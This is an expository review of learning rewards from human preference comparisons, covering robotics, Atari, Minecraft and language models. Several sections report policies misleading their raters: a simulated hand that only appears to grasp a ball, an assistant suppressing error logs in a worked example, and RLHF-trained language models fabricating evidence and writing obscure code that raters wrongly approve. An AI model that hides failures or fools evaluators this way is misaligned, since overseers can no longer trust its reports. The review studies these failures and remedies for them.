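Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn more reward from a reward model, without access to the simulator's own reward. The second sends raters pairs of short clips from the policy's trajectories. The third fits the reward model to the raters' answers. Because all three keep running, raters see what the policy currently does, including any odd behaviour it has just learned.

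Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The rater can pick one, call a tie, or say the two can't be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. The reward model scores every time step, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the sum of those scores over each clip, so fitting it turns a judgement about a whole clip into a reward for each step. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

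"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tried to keep the simulator from revealing the goal. It blacked out the score on the Atari screen. In the robotics tasks, an attempt normally ends when the robot falls over, which would teach the policy that falling is bad, so the paper replaced the early ending with a penalty that the policy had to learn about from comparisons. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were instructed to compare how far each robot's centre had moved to the right, and to use its height to break ties. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

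### Results on robots and on games

On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also trained policies on each task with synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. On the task with the four-legged Ant robot, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the contractors who gave them had been told to prefer an upright robot.

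With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward may be easier to follow because it gives credit to whatever usually comes just before success. In the published version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the scale of the rewards or the policy's bonus for acting randomly may have caused the difference. Each human-labelled result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers did the labelling on two of the eight tasks.

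The best-known result is a backflip. No standard reward exists for it, so a researcher judged clips of Hopper, a simulated robot, and after about 900 comparisons it could flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, reports that this took under an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. It also reports that a reward function for the same trick took two hours to write by hand and produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The evidence for these tricks is video, as there is no score to check them against.

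Results were mixed across seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match reinforcement learning from the game score. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on synthetic labels eventually did almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but the one trained on human labels never beat the first level. Both policies used the same algorithm and started from random behaviour, so the difference must come from the labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge, which supports the rival explanation that raters cannot see enough.

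In Breakout and SpaceInvaders, by contrast, even training on synthetic labels never matched training on the true score. The runs trained on comparisons had to infer the reward from a few thousand choices, using a reward model that was learning to interpret the screen at the same time. Rater error cannot explain the gap, because the labels were synthetic, and neither can the missing prior, because the policies trained on the true score also started from random weights.

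In Enduro, by contrast, the policy trained on raters' choices outperformed the one trained on the true score. The aim of this driving game is to pass other cars, which the reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, rarely did by chance, so the true score gave it little to learn from. Synthetic labels had the same problem. The raters, who were ordinary contractors, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which is the partial credit discussed earlier.

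### Why a random start was enough

Simulated steps cost almost nothing, so a policy that learns very slowly is tolerable in simulation, though it would not be on a physical robot arm. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which at 15 steps a second is about 930 hours of play, or nearly 39 days. It took about a day on one rented machine and cost roughly $25. The raters saw about five hours of that play, around half of one percent of the steps, and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the raters' time cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

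Random behaviour also varies in quality over short periods. Hopper with random weights has practically no chance of doing a backflip, but raters could still choose between two clips when the robot tipped backwards a little further in one of them. Nearly every pair of clips can therefore be useful, not only the rare pair with exactly one success.

The loop then repeats from the improved policy. A quarter of the 700 robot comparisons came from the randomly initialized policy and the rest from its successors. With no fixed reference policy or KL penalty, nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. If each round produces better behaviour to reinforce, the effect resembles that of the repeated resets Huang and colleagues proposed for language models.

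The robots' reward functions were also relatively easy to learn, because the reward models received quantities such as positions and velocities, and the true rewards were at most quadratic functions of these inputs. Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler method would have worked for these tasks alone. In Atari, the reward model took pixels as input, and the results were less consistent even with nearly eight times as many labels. So the simulator seems to have supplied some of the features that a language model gets from pretraining.

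The KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point, was harder to replace. In one experiment, the reward model was trained only on comparisons collected at the start. In Pong this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labels were synthetic and all correct, so labelling errors were not the cause. The most likely reason is that an untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so its clips teach a reward model a lot about missing and little about winning. Collecting new comparisons regularly fixed this, because they came from situations the policy had since reached. New labels can therefore replace a KL penalty, but they require a rater throughout training.

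These successes also call for caution because the tasks were standard benchmarks, and reinforcement learning from random weights could already solve most of them with the true reward. Random exploration was therefore known to be sufficient for most of these tasks. A stricter test of the coverage explanation would use tasks where random exploration is not sufficient.

### Adding human demonstrations

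*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to play well without demonstrations because a random player seldom scores. The other six games came from the earlier study. An expert game tester had played three to nine episodes of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes.

The policy first learned to imitate the expert, then went through the same cycle of clips, comparisons and reinforcement learning. The demonstrations stayed in its training data throughout, and it was penalised whenever it rated another action nearly as highly as the expert's. This penalty serves roughly the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Most labels were synthetic, though contractors labelled some of the runs with 6,800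 or 3,400 comparisons.

Without demonstrations, comparisons produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and adding more comparisons did not help in Hero. Demonstrations made a large difference in all three. In Qbert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

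This is close to a direct test of the coverage explanation, and the result supports it. The labels were synthetic, so they were never wrong, and the simulator ran just as fast with demonstrations as without. Only the starting policy and the guidance from the demonstrations changed.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The table gives average scores for the expert and for two sets of policies that started from the expert's demonstrations. One set then learned from 6,800 synthetic comparisons, plus some automatic ones that always preferred an expert's clip to one from the early policy. The other set learned from the true game score.

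| Game | Expert player | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |

In Montezuma's Revenge the policy reached about 9% of the expert's score, but a policy trained on the true score reached only 14%, so the use of comparisons accounts for little of the shortfall. An hour or so of one person's play gives a policy much less to start from than the text a language model learns from. The gap between 9% and 14% also somewhat understates how well the comparisons worked, because they covered less than 1% of the policy's experience.

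In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to surface for air, and the problem seems to lie in the comparisons themselves. Running out of air ends the game, but the researchers attached only a small penalty to this, and the policy gained more from the extra time spent shooting. The preferences also failed to convey how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies. A comparison records only which clip was better, so, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, rewards of 10 and 11 give the same label as rewards of 10 and 100.

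Staying close to the starting behaviour helped where that behaviour was good and hurt where it was poor. The expert was weak at Enduro and Pong, and in Enduro, training with demonstrations produced a worse policy than training on comparisons alone. When the researchers gradually removed the penalty for departing from the expert, performance rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

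Human labels did worse than synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which mattered little in most games but a good deal in Montezuma's Revenge. The other problems came from raters trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. Rewarding apparent progress had allowed training to succeed in Enduro in 2017, but it is hard to rely on because it helps only when the rater's idea of progress leads to the goal.

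Ibarz and colleagues also tried to give the reward model a better start by building it on part of an image classifier trained on photographs, which helped slightly in a few games. Copying the policy's weights into the reward model instead, which is roughly what RLHF does with a language model, destabilized training. Of the three contributions a prior can make, these experiments therefore gave the least support to features, although photographs may be poor preparation for Atari screens.

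### Exploring before the first question

Demonstrations are hard to collect for many robots. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried to get variety without them. Before anyone answers a question, the policy spends 10,000 steps exploring with an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. For each state s the reward is

log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest of the states visited so far, so the policy earns more the further it gets from anything it has seen. The first clips then show a range of coherent movements instead of twitching. PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm recalculates the reward on every stored step, so that the policy can go on learning from all of them.

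On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 labels. Exploration was only part of the reason, since recalculating old rewards gave a significant gain by itself on the four-legged walker, and exploration added more. Adding the exploration stage to the 2017 method also improved it on two of the three tasks.

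Robot manipulation took far more labels. On six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop jobs such as opening drawers and pressing buttons, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward, but with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 synthetic labels on four tasks and up to 50,000 on the hardest two. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, a person would take about 67 hours to provide 50,000 labels.

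Lee and colleagues made the comparisons themselves in a few smaller runs, each taking at most an hour. They taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, against about 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. They also used 200 comparisons to teach a robot that had learned to get a perfect score by walking on one leg to use both. The evidence for these results is a few frames and videos, and the raters were the method's designers.

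Opening a drawer needs many more labels than walking because a robot arm must reach the handle before it can pull well or badly. Until it learns to reach, no pair of clips shows how to pull. A walking robot's body is always in view, and any movement can be a little better or worse. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) make this point about Meta-World in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, and they found that unsupervised exploration gave no large improvement there. Exploring new states covers much of what a running robot can do, but it seldom gets an arm to grip a particular handle, as demonstrations do.

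### Pretraining the reward model

Hejna and Sadigh left the policy random and pretrained the reward model instead. They took ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 variations of each, and generated 6,000 synthetic comparisons per variation, 1.5 million in all. They then used model-agnostic meta-learning to look for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task's comparisons would give a good reward model. Each time new labels arrived, they reset the reward model to these weights and adapted it to all the labels so far.

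They then tested the method on six unfamiliar tasks, using a twentieth of the largest number of labels PEBBLE had used on each. It solved almost all of them with a success rate near 100%, and it matched training on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. However, a twentieth of 50,000 is still 2,500 labels, and these were also synthetic.

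The human trials used easier tasks. One person, who knew both preference learning and the benchmarks, trained policies on two Meta-World tasks and two simpler ones. Answering all the questions took 22 minutes to an hour per task, including time spent waiting for the policies to train. Three more people who knew robot learning repeated the simplest arm task, reaching an unseen target, with 48 comparisons per policy. The pretrained reward model did better than PEBBLE for every user. Performance dropped only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time.

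In these trials, people often could not see a difference between the clips they were asked to compare, a problem that does not arise with synthetic labels. Like Christiano and colleagues, Hejna and Sadigh picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, since those should be the most informative. But a program can detect that one arm was a few millimetres closer to the handle, while a rater cannot, so they added a button for skipping a pair and picked more of the pairs at random. Users found the Meta-World questions easier to answer with the pretrained reward model than with PEBBLE, probably because the pretrained model drew the arm towards objects, which made the clips visibly different. A prior in the reward model can thus improve coverage indirectly, by quickly moving the policy to states where people can see differences between clips.

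Pretraining the reward model was a disadvantage on the door-closing task. PEBBLE made real progress by letting the arm slam into the door, while the pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very unlike the ten pretraining tasks.

They also moved policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm. On two reaching targets, the arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres away, against 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. On two block-pushing targets, the average errors were 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres, against 28.0 and 17.3. They defined success as getting within 2.5 centimetres when reaching and 5 when pushing, so none of these averages counts as a success. All the learning was in simulation, and it is unclear how much of the error came from the move to hardware.

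### Reward models that learn the wrong cause

Correct labels and a good fit do not guarantee a good reward model. The winning clip in a comparison usually differs from the loser in several ways, and the label does not record which of them mattered. Suppose raters want the arm near the cup, but in every winning clip it is also moving faster. A reward model could fit those comparisons perfectly by rewarding speed alone. It would keep predicting the raters' choices well until the policy learned to move the arm fast without bringing it near the cup. Researchers call this problem causal confusion or reward misidentification (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022).

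Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward model that had trained one policy successfully could still contain loopholes. They froze the reward model from their most successful run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than the original, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the reward model's estimate of its play rose steeply while the true score collapsed. The original policy had avoided lasting trouble because new comparisons corrected the reward model whenever the policy found a loophole. The new policy found loopholes that the original had never reached, and no new comparisons were being collected to correct them.

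The labels in that experiment were synthetic. With human labels, it is also unclear what the reward model should recover. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted a learned reward for Hopper against the true one and found that it missed much of the underlying structure. The reward model may not be the only cause of the mismatch. A rater may attend to only one part of a clip, which breaks the assumption that a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores. The raters were also looking for balance and for not falling over, while the benchmark rewards moving forward as well.

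An and colleagues therefore dropped the reward model. They trained a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and then moved the policy's actions towards those in the preferred clip and away from those in the other. Without a smoothing term, the network could predict a strong preference between two clips that overlapped almost completely. With 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, the method did at least as well on every task as the earlier preference-based methods they tested. On the more complex control tasks, it even beat methods that learned from the true reward.

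That is fewer than the 700 comparisons per task in 2017, but these policies learned from large sets of recorded attempts instead of having to find good behaviour by trial and error. For a robot hand and a kitchen robot, the recordings included human demonstrations. The comparisons were needed only to identify which recorded behaviours to copy.

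## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball

In the Atari experiments, raters sometimes gave misleading labels because they cared about something other than the score. Raters can also misread what happened in a clip. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's June 2017 post announcing the first of those experiments, people compared clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

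The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post includes a short animation of the false grasp but does not report how often it occurred, how many comparisons came before it, or how often the hand really held the ball once the lines were added. The case therefore shows that a policy can fool raters in this way, but not how common this is.

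### Raters judge what they see

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters know what each attempt was worth. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. Their rater sees only part of what happened, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief about the rest. A trajectory y then has a true reward r(y) and an apparent reward

a(y) = the average of r(y′) over all the trajectories y′ that the rater thinks may lie behind the view, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

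The rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(a(y₁) − a(y₂)). Training is otherwise unchanged, so the reward model learns a instead of r. If a given trajectory always produces the same view, RLHF arrives at the policy with the highest average apparent reward, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. DPO has the same problem because it fits an implicit reward to the same choices.

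Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better than the best policy, and raters overestimate its attempts more than they do the best policy's. In overjustification, raters underestimate its attempts less, but its true reward is lower because it gives up real performance to make its good behaviour visible, as a robot arm would if it stopped to hold every object up to the camera. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the one that looks best must show at least one of these failures. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, because training raises the probability of whatever raters choose, and here they chose the clips in which the hand hid the gap.

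In one of their examples, a software assistant has installed a graphics driver and can go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. It can stop, try the installation normally, or try it with a setting that suppresses error messages. The total reward is 11 if the installation works, 1 if the assistant stops, −4 if the installation fails and the error appears in the log, and −5 if it fails and the error is hidden. Raters see only the log, so if it ends after the driver, they can't tell whether the assistant stopped or tried and failed with the error suppressed.

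Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The short log then has an apparent reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Suppressing errors has a true average reward of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but its apparent average reward is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. In the table's harder case, the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

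| Assistant's policy | True reward, even odds | Apparent reward, even odds | True reward, hard case | Apparent reward, hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At even odds, training picks the policy that suppresses errors, although the one that logs them is better. This failure is called deceptive inflation. In the hard case, the assistant ought to stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure, so training picks a logged attempt that fails nine times in ten, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues confirmed both results by training on the choices of a simulated rater. More suspicious raters would only partly solve the problem. At even odds, a rater who thought a hidden failure more than 83% likely would remove the incentive to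 suppress errors, but the same suspicion makes honest stopping look bad.

The image of a robot hand in front of a ball has the same role as the short log. It could show either a real grasp or an empty hand, and the raters in 2017 evidently thought a real grasp was much more likely.

### Would a better starting policy have prevented it?

Lang and colleagues leave out the KL penalty, so the starting policy has no influence on their result. With the penalty, it does. Under the closed form for the best penalized policy, the ratio between the probabilities of two behaviours is

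π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × exp((a(y₁) − a(y₂))/β).

If raters think the two behaviours look equally good, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference policy. The comparisons then contain no information about which behaviour really grasps the ball.

In an invented example, a policy cloned from human operators really grasps the ball in 30% of attempts. It makes the false grasp only once in 10,000 attempts, because operators have no reason to wave the hand in front of the camera. If both behaviours have an a/β of 5 and everything else has 0, ideal fine-tuning raises the true grasp to about 98% of attempts and the false one to about 0.03%, which leaves the ratio between them at 3,000 to 1.

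A policy with random weights will probably find the false grasp more easily, since the hand only has to be in roughly the right part of the image, while a real grasp needs the fingers on both sides of the ball and closing at the right moment. Suppose the false grasp starts with a probability of one in a million and the real one with one in a billion. The ratio between them then stays at 1,000 to 1. One round of penalized training would leave both rare, but after three rounds, with the reference policy reset each time, about 77% of attempts would be false grasps and less than 0.1% would be real ones.

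Giving partial credit probably makes this worse, because raters can only judge progress by how it looks. A hand moving across the image towards the ball looks like progress even if it is at the wrong depth.

This is a reason to think a rich prior would have prevented the false grasp, but no one measured these probabilities, and the 2017 experiments had no KL penalty to preserve any ratio. The argument also holds only if the two behaviours look equally good. If the false grasp looked better by 8 units of a/β, it would become as likely as the true one even in the cloned policy, because exp(8) is about 3,000. With repeated resets, a gap of only 1 would have the same effect after eight rounds.

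A cloned policy also makes mistakes that look like success. Operators don't try to fool the camera, but a policy that copies them imperfectly will often close the gripper a few millimetres short. Suppose 10% of the cloned policy's attempts are near misses that raters can't tell from a grasp. True grasps are then only three times as common as near misses, and fine-tuning that makes both more common ends with about 74% true grasps and 25% near misses. A human prior therefore protects well against strange exploits but much less well against ordinary mistakes that look fine on video.

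### Readers of text can be fooled too

Language models have the richest priors of any policies, and raters can read every word of their answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether either advantage is enough to keep trained models from misleading their raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two kinds of task. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. The models had seven billion parameters and had learned to imitate good answers before RLHF.

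The researchers trained on three rewards. For the passage questions, one reward model learned from people's judgements of answers to such questions, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

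They then hired 35 people to judge the passage answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each passage answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table gives the results in percent, with the change in approval in percentage points. The last column counts only questions that both models got wrong.

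| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

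Approval rose after RLHF, but the models hardly got better at the tasks. Raters got worse at judging answers because the wrong ones became harder to spot. The models invented more convincing evidence and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote. The raters did not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

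When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, their answers became more accurate and they misled people far less often. This supports the explanation that raters' limited view is a serious obstacle, even in the setting where preference fine-tuning is supposed to work best. The experiment covered only two kinds of task, with strict time limits. It also dates from 2024 and used small models, so its percentages are not estimates for current assistants.

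The prior-ratio argument explains why pretraining didn't help. People write many persuasive arguments for false conclusions, so a pretrained model covers them well. If the model also has trouble finding the right answer, its prior doesn't strongly favour true answers over convincing false ones. A broad prior can contain many real successes and many imitations, and the argument depends on the ratio between them.

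Preference fine-tuning may seem to work less well for robots than for language models partly because the two fields measure success differently, although it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. Developers often judge a language model by whether people prefer its answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so training that makes a model more convincing counts as success even if its answers are no more accurate. Researchers usually judge a robot by whether it did the task. If they judged robots by raters' approval, the hand that only appeared to grasp the ball would have been a success.

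### How well people judge robots from video

The best recent evidence suggests that people usually agree about whether a robot succeeded. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,500 attempts at 65 household actions in a simulated kitchen, such as closing a door or putting a mug under a coffee machine. Annotators saw the instruction, the starting scene and the final frames from several cameras, and judged 3,762 of the attempts successful. A second annotator independently judged 1,000 of the attempts and gave the same label on 95.4% of them. The contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT agreed on about 73% of pairs, though deciding whether a door is closed is easier than deciding which of two essays is better.

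Two people who watch the same misleading clip will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. The raters of the false grasp may well have agreed perfectly. Averaging over more raters doesn't solve this problem. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated the quality of 800 videos of simulated robots on a five-point scale. Individual ratings correlated at 0.82, the average of all eight was very reliable, and the paper estimates that a ninth rater would add almost nothing. But averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from rater to rater, so it can't correct an illusion that the camera creates for everyone.

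It is also hard to find a better standard than human judgement. A simulator records the position of every object, yet the kitchen simulator's success checks matched human judgements on only 69.1% of attempts. They accepted 22.3% of the failures and rejected 37.2% of the successes. The check for the coffee machine accepted a mug lying on its side, because it tested only whether the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper was out of the way. So replacing raters with a measurement helps only if the measurement covers everything that people care about.

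Lyu and colleagues designed an automatic judge that agreed with people on 96.8% of attempts. Its remaining errors mostly involved appliances switching on and doors that were almost closed, which are hard to judge from video because the evidence is brief, hidden or a matter of millimetres. *RoboJev* (2026), which describes another automatic judge, lists similar limits. No judge can confirm success if the object or the target is out of view, as often happens with a wrist camera, or if the clip ends too soon.

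*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them recorded on real robots. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, for which guessing gives 0.5. The best judge scored 0.77. Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on contact, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks such as fitting parts together. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to assume success, the same bias that rewarded the false grasp in 2017. People may do better than these AI judges, but the difficult cases include a gripper that looks closed without touching anything, which is very similar to that false grasp.

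### What raters assume the robot can do

A rater can see both clips perfectly and still choose badly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that people judge an action partly by what they expect the agent to do next. For example, a robot carrying a full cup might take a short route along the edge of a table or a longer one through the middle. A rater who assumes the robot is steady may prefer the short route, and training on that preference will send a clumsy robot along the edge. The paper reports a human study in which giving people different ideas of the agent's ability changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. This problem should be smaller for written answers, because the model has nothing left to do once the answer is finished.

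In a related result, Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would give the right feedback on average, even without seeing anything. Real raters know much less than this about a robot, especially one whose behaviour changes every few hours of training.

Rewording the question might make raters think about the right things, but the evidence is weak. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording had the intended effect in a task with predictable results, but the effect was fairly small. In a task involving chance, rewording shifted preferences significantly, but not towards the way of judging the researchers wanted.

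### Ways to show raters more

The remaining remedies give raters better evidence. The table compares four of them on the false grasp, based on how each one works rather than on head-to-head tests.

| Remedy | How it would expose the false grasp | Main cost | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth cues drawn into the image | Shows that the hand is nearer to the camera than the ball | Very little in simulation, but a real scene needs accurate 3D tracking | Whether the fingers touch the ball |
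| More cameras | Shows the gap from the side | Equipment, and more footage to watch for each comparison | Contact behind the fingers, gaps of a few millimetres |
| Force, touch or weight sensors | Shows that the fingers carry no load | Equipment, and rules for what counts as success | Anything the sensor does not measure, such as a mug lying on its side |
| A judge in the room | Lets the judge look from any angle | A person present at every attempt | Brief events, and anything inside a closed container |

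The most common remedy is to add cameras. The judge built by Lyu and colleagues uses three views, partly because a gripper close to an object can hide that it has let go. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), annotators worked from a camera on the robot's head and could check the wrist camera when they needed to judge positions. Cropping the same footage can also help. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the region that decided the outcome, their strongest judge's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, though the crop introduced 160 new errors while fixing 223.

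Sensors seem underused. Four of the 14 collections in FailBench include force or sound recordings, but the test used only images. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) provides the robot's recorded measurements with synchronized video for about 990 attempts by a physical arm and its human operators, so that others can check each label. A record of how far a gripper closed would settle many doubtful grasps, because fingers with a ball between them can't close completely.

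Lang and colleagues suggest correcting for this mathematically by building the rater's beliefs into the reward model. This led to the best policy in three of four small test cases. It failed in the even-odds version of the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. No analysis of a rater's choices can separate two things that always look the same to them, so the only solution is extra evidence. Lang and colleagues mention combining many judgements from partial views with a few from complete ones.

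Better judging has improved a pretrained robot policy, but only modestly so far. Lyu and colleagues used a smaller version of their judge, which agrees with people 91.2% of the time, to supply rewards for reinforcement learning on 15 simulated kitchen tasks. The starting policy succeeded in 50.2% of attempts. Training on the simulator's own checks raised this to 52.0%, training on the judge's verdicts raised it to 54.6%, and giving partial credit for near misses raised it to 56.6%. These figures are rough because the training was very short and the researchers used their own full judge to decide which test attempts had succeeded. If poor visibility were the main obstacle for robots, a judge this close to human opinion might have made a bigger difference, even in a short run.

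## Minecraft agents with and without pretraining on human play

A program can read a Minecraft player's inventory directly, so experiments in the game can avoid human raters and their mistakes. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI ran nearly the same reinforcement learning from a random start and from policies that had first learned to imitate human players. They report that the policy trained from a random start made almost no progress, while the best pretrained policy sometimes made one of the hardest tools in the game. They wrote the reward by hand, so the experiment tests whether pretraining helps a policy explore and keep its skills, but not how well it learns from human comparisons.

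### Learning to act from unlabelled video

In Minecraft, players roam a world made of blocks, gather materials and craft them into tools. The web has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed, which behaviour cloning needs. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while a program recorded the screen, keys and mouse. On 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. For example, if the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the key that opens it.

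The model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement on contractor play that it had not trained on. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have worked nearly as well.

The researchers found about 270,000 hours of video through web searches and kept roughly 70,000 after removing other game modes and footage overlaid with logos or a picture of the player. The inverse dynamics model labelled these videos with actions, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to copy those actions.

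The policy plays much as a person does, receiving a small image of the screen and acting 20 times a second. Each action is one of 8,461 combinations of keys, mouse buttons and whether to move the mouse. If the mouse moves, the policy also picks one of 121 movements. This interface makes exploration very hard. Chopping a single log while already facing a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 10^18 tries.

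After pretraining, the policy could chop trees and turn logs into planks. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. But how well the policy played before fine-tuning was a poor guide to what it had learned. Its play stopped improving a third of the way through pretraining, yet policies fine-tuned from later checkpoints kept improving. Similarly, a model with 71 million parameters played better than the full-sized one before fine-tuning but worse afterward.

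### Fine-tuning for a diamond pickaxe

The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Skilled players usually take more than 20 minutes. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron in a furnace, and use an iron pickaxe to dig out diamonds.

The reward gave points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, up to a set quantity of each. A log earned an eighth of a point, a wooden pickaxe 1, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. The maximum for all items through the iron pickaxe was 24 points. Each run trained a policy with about 248 million parameters for about 1.4 million episodes, or nearly 27 years of play.

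| Starting policy | KL penalty | Reward reached | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks, no reliable log collection |
| Pretrained on 70,000 hours of video | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelting |
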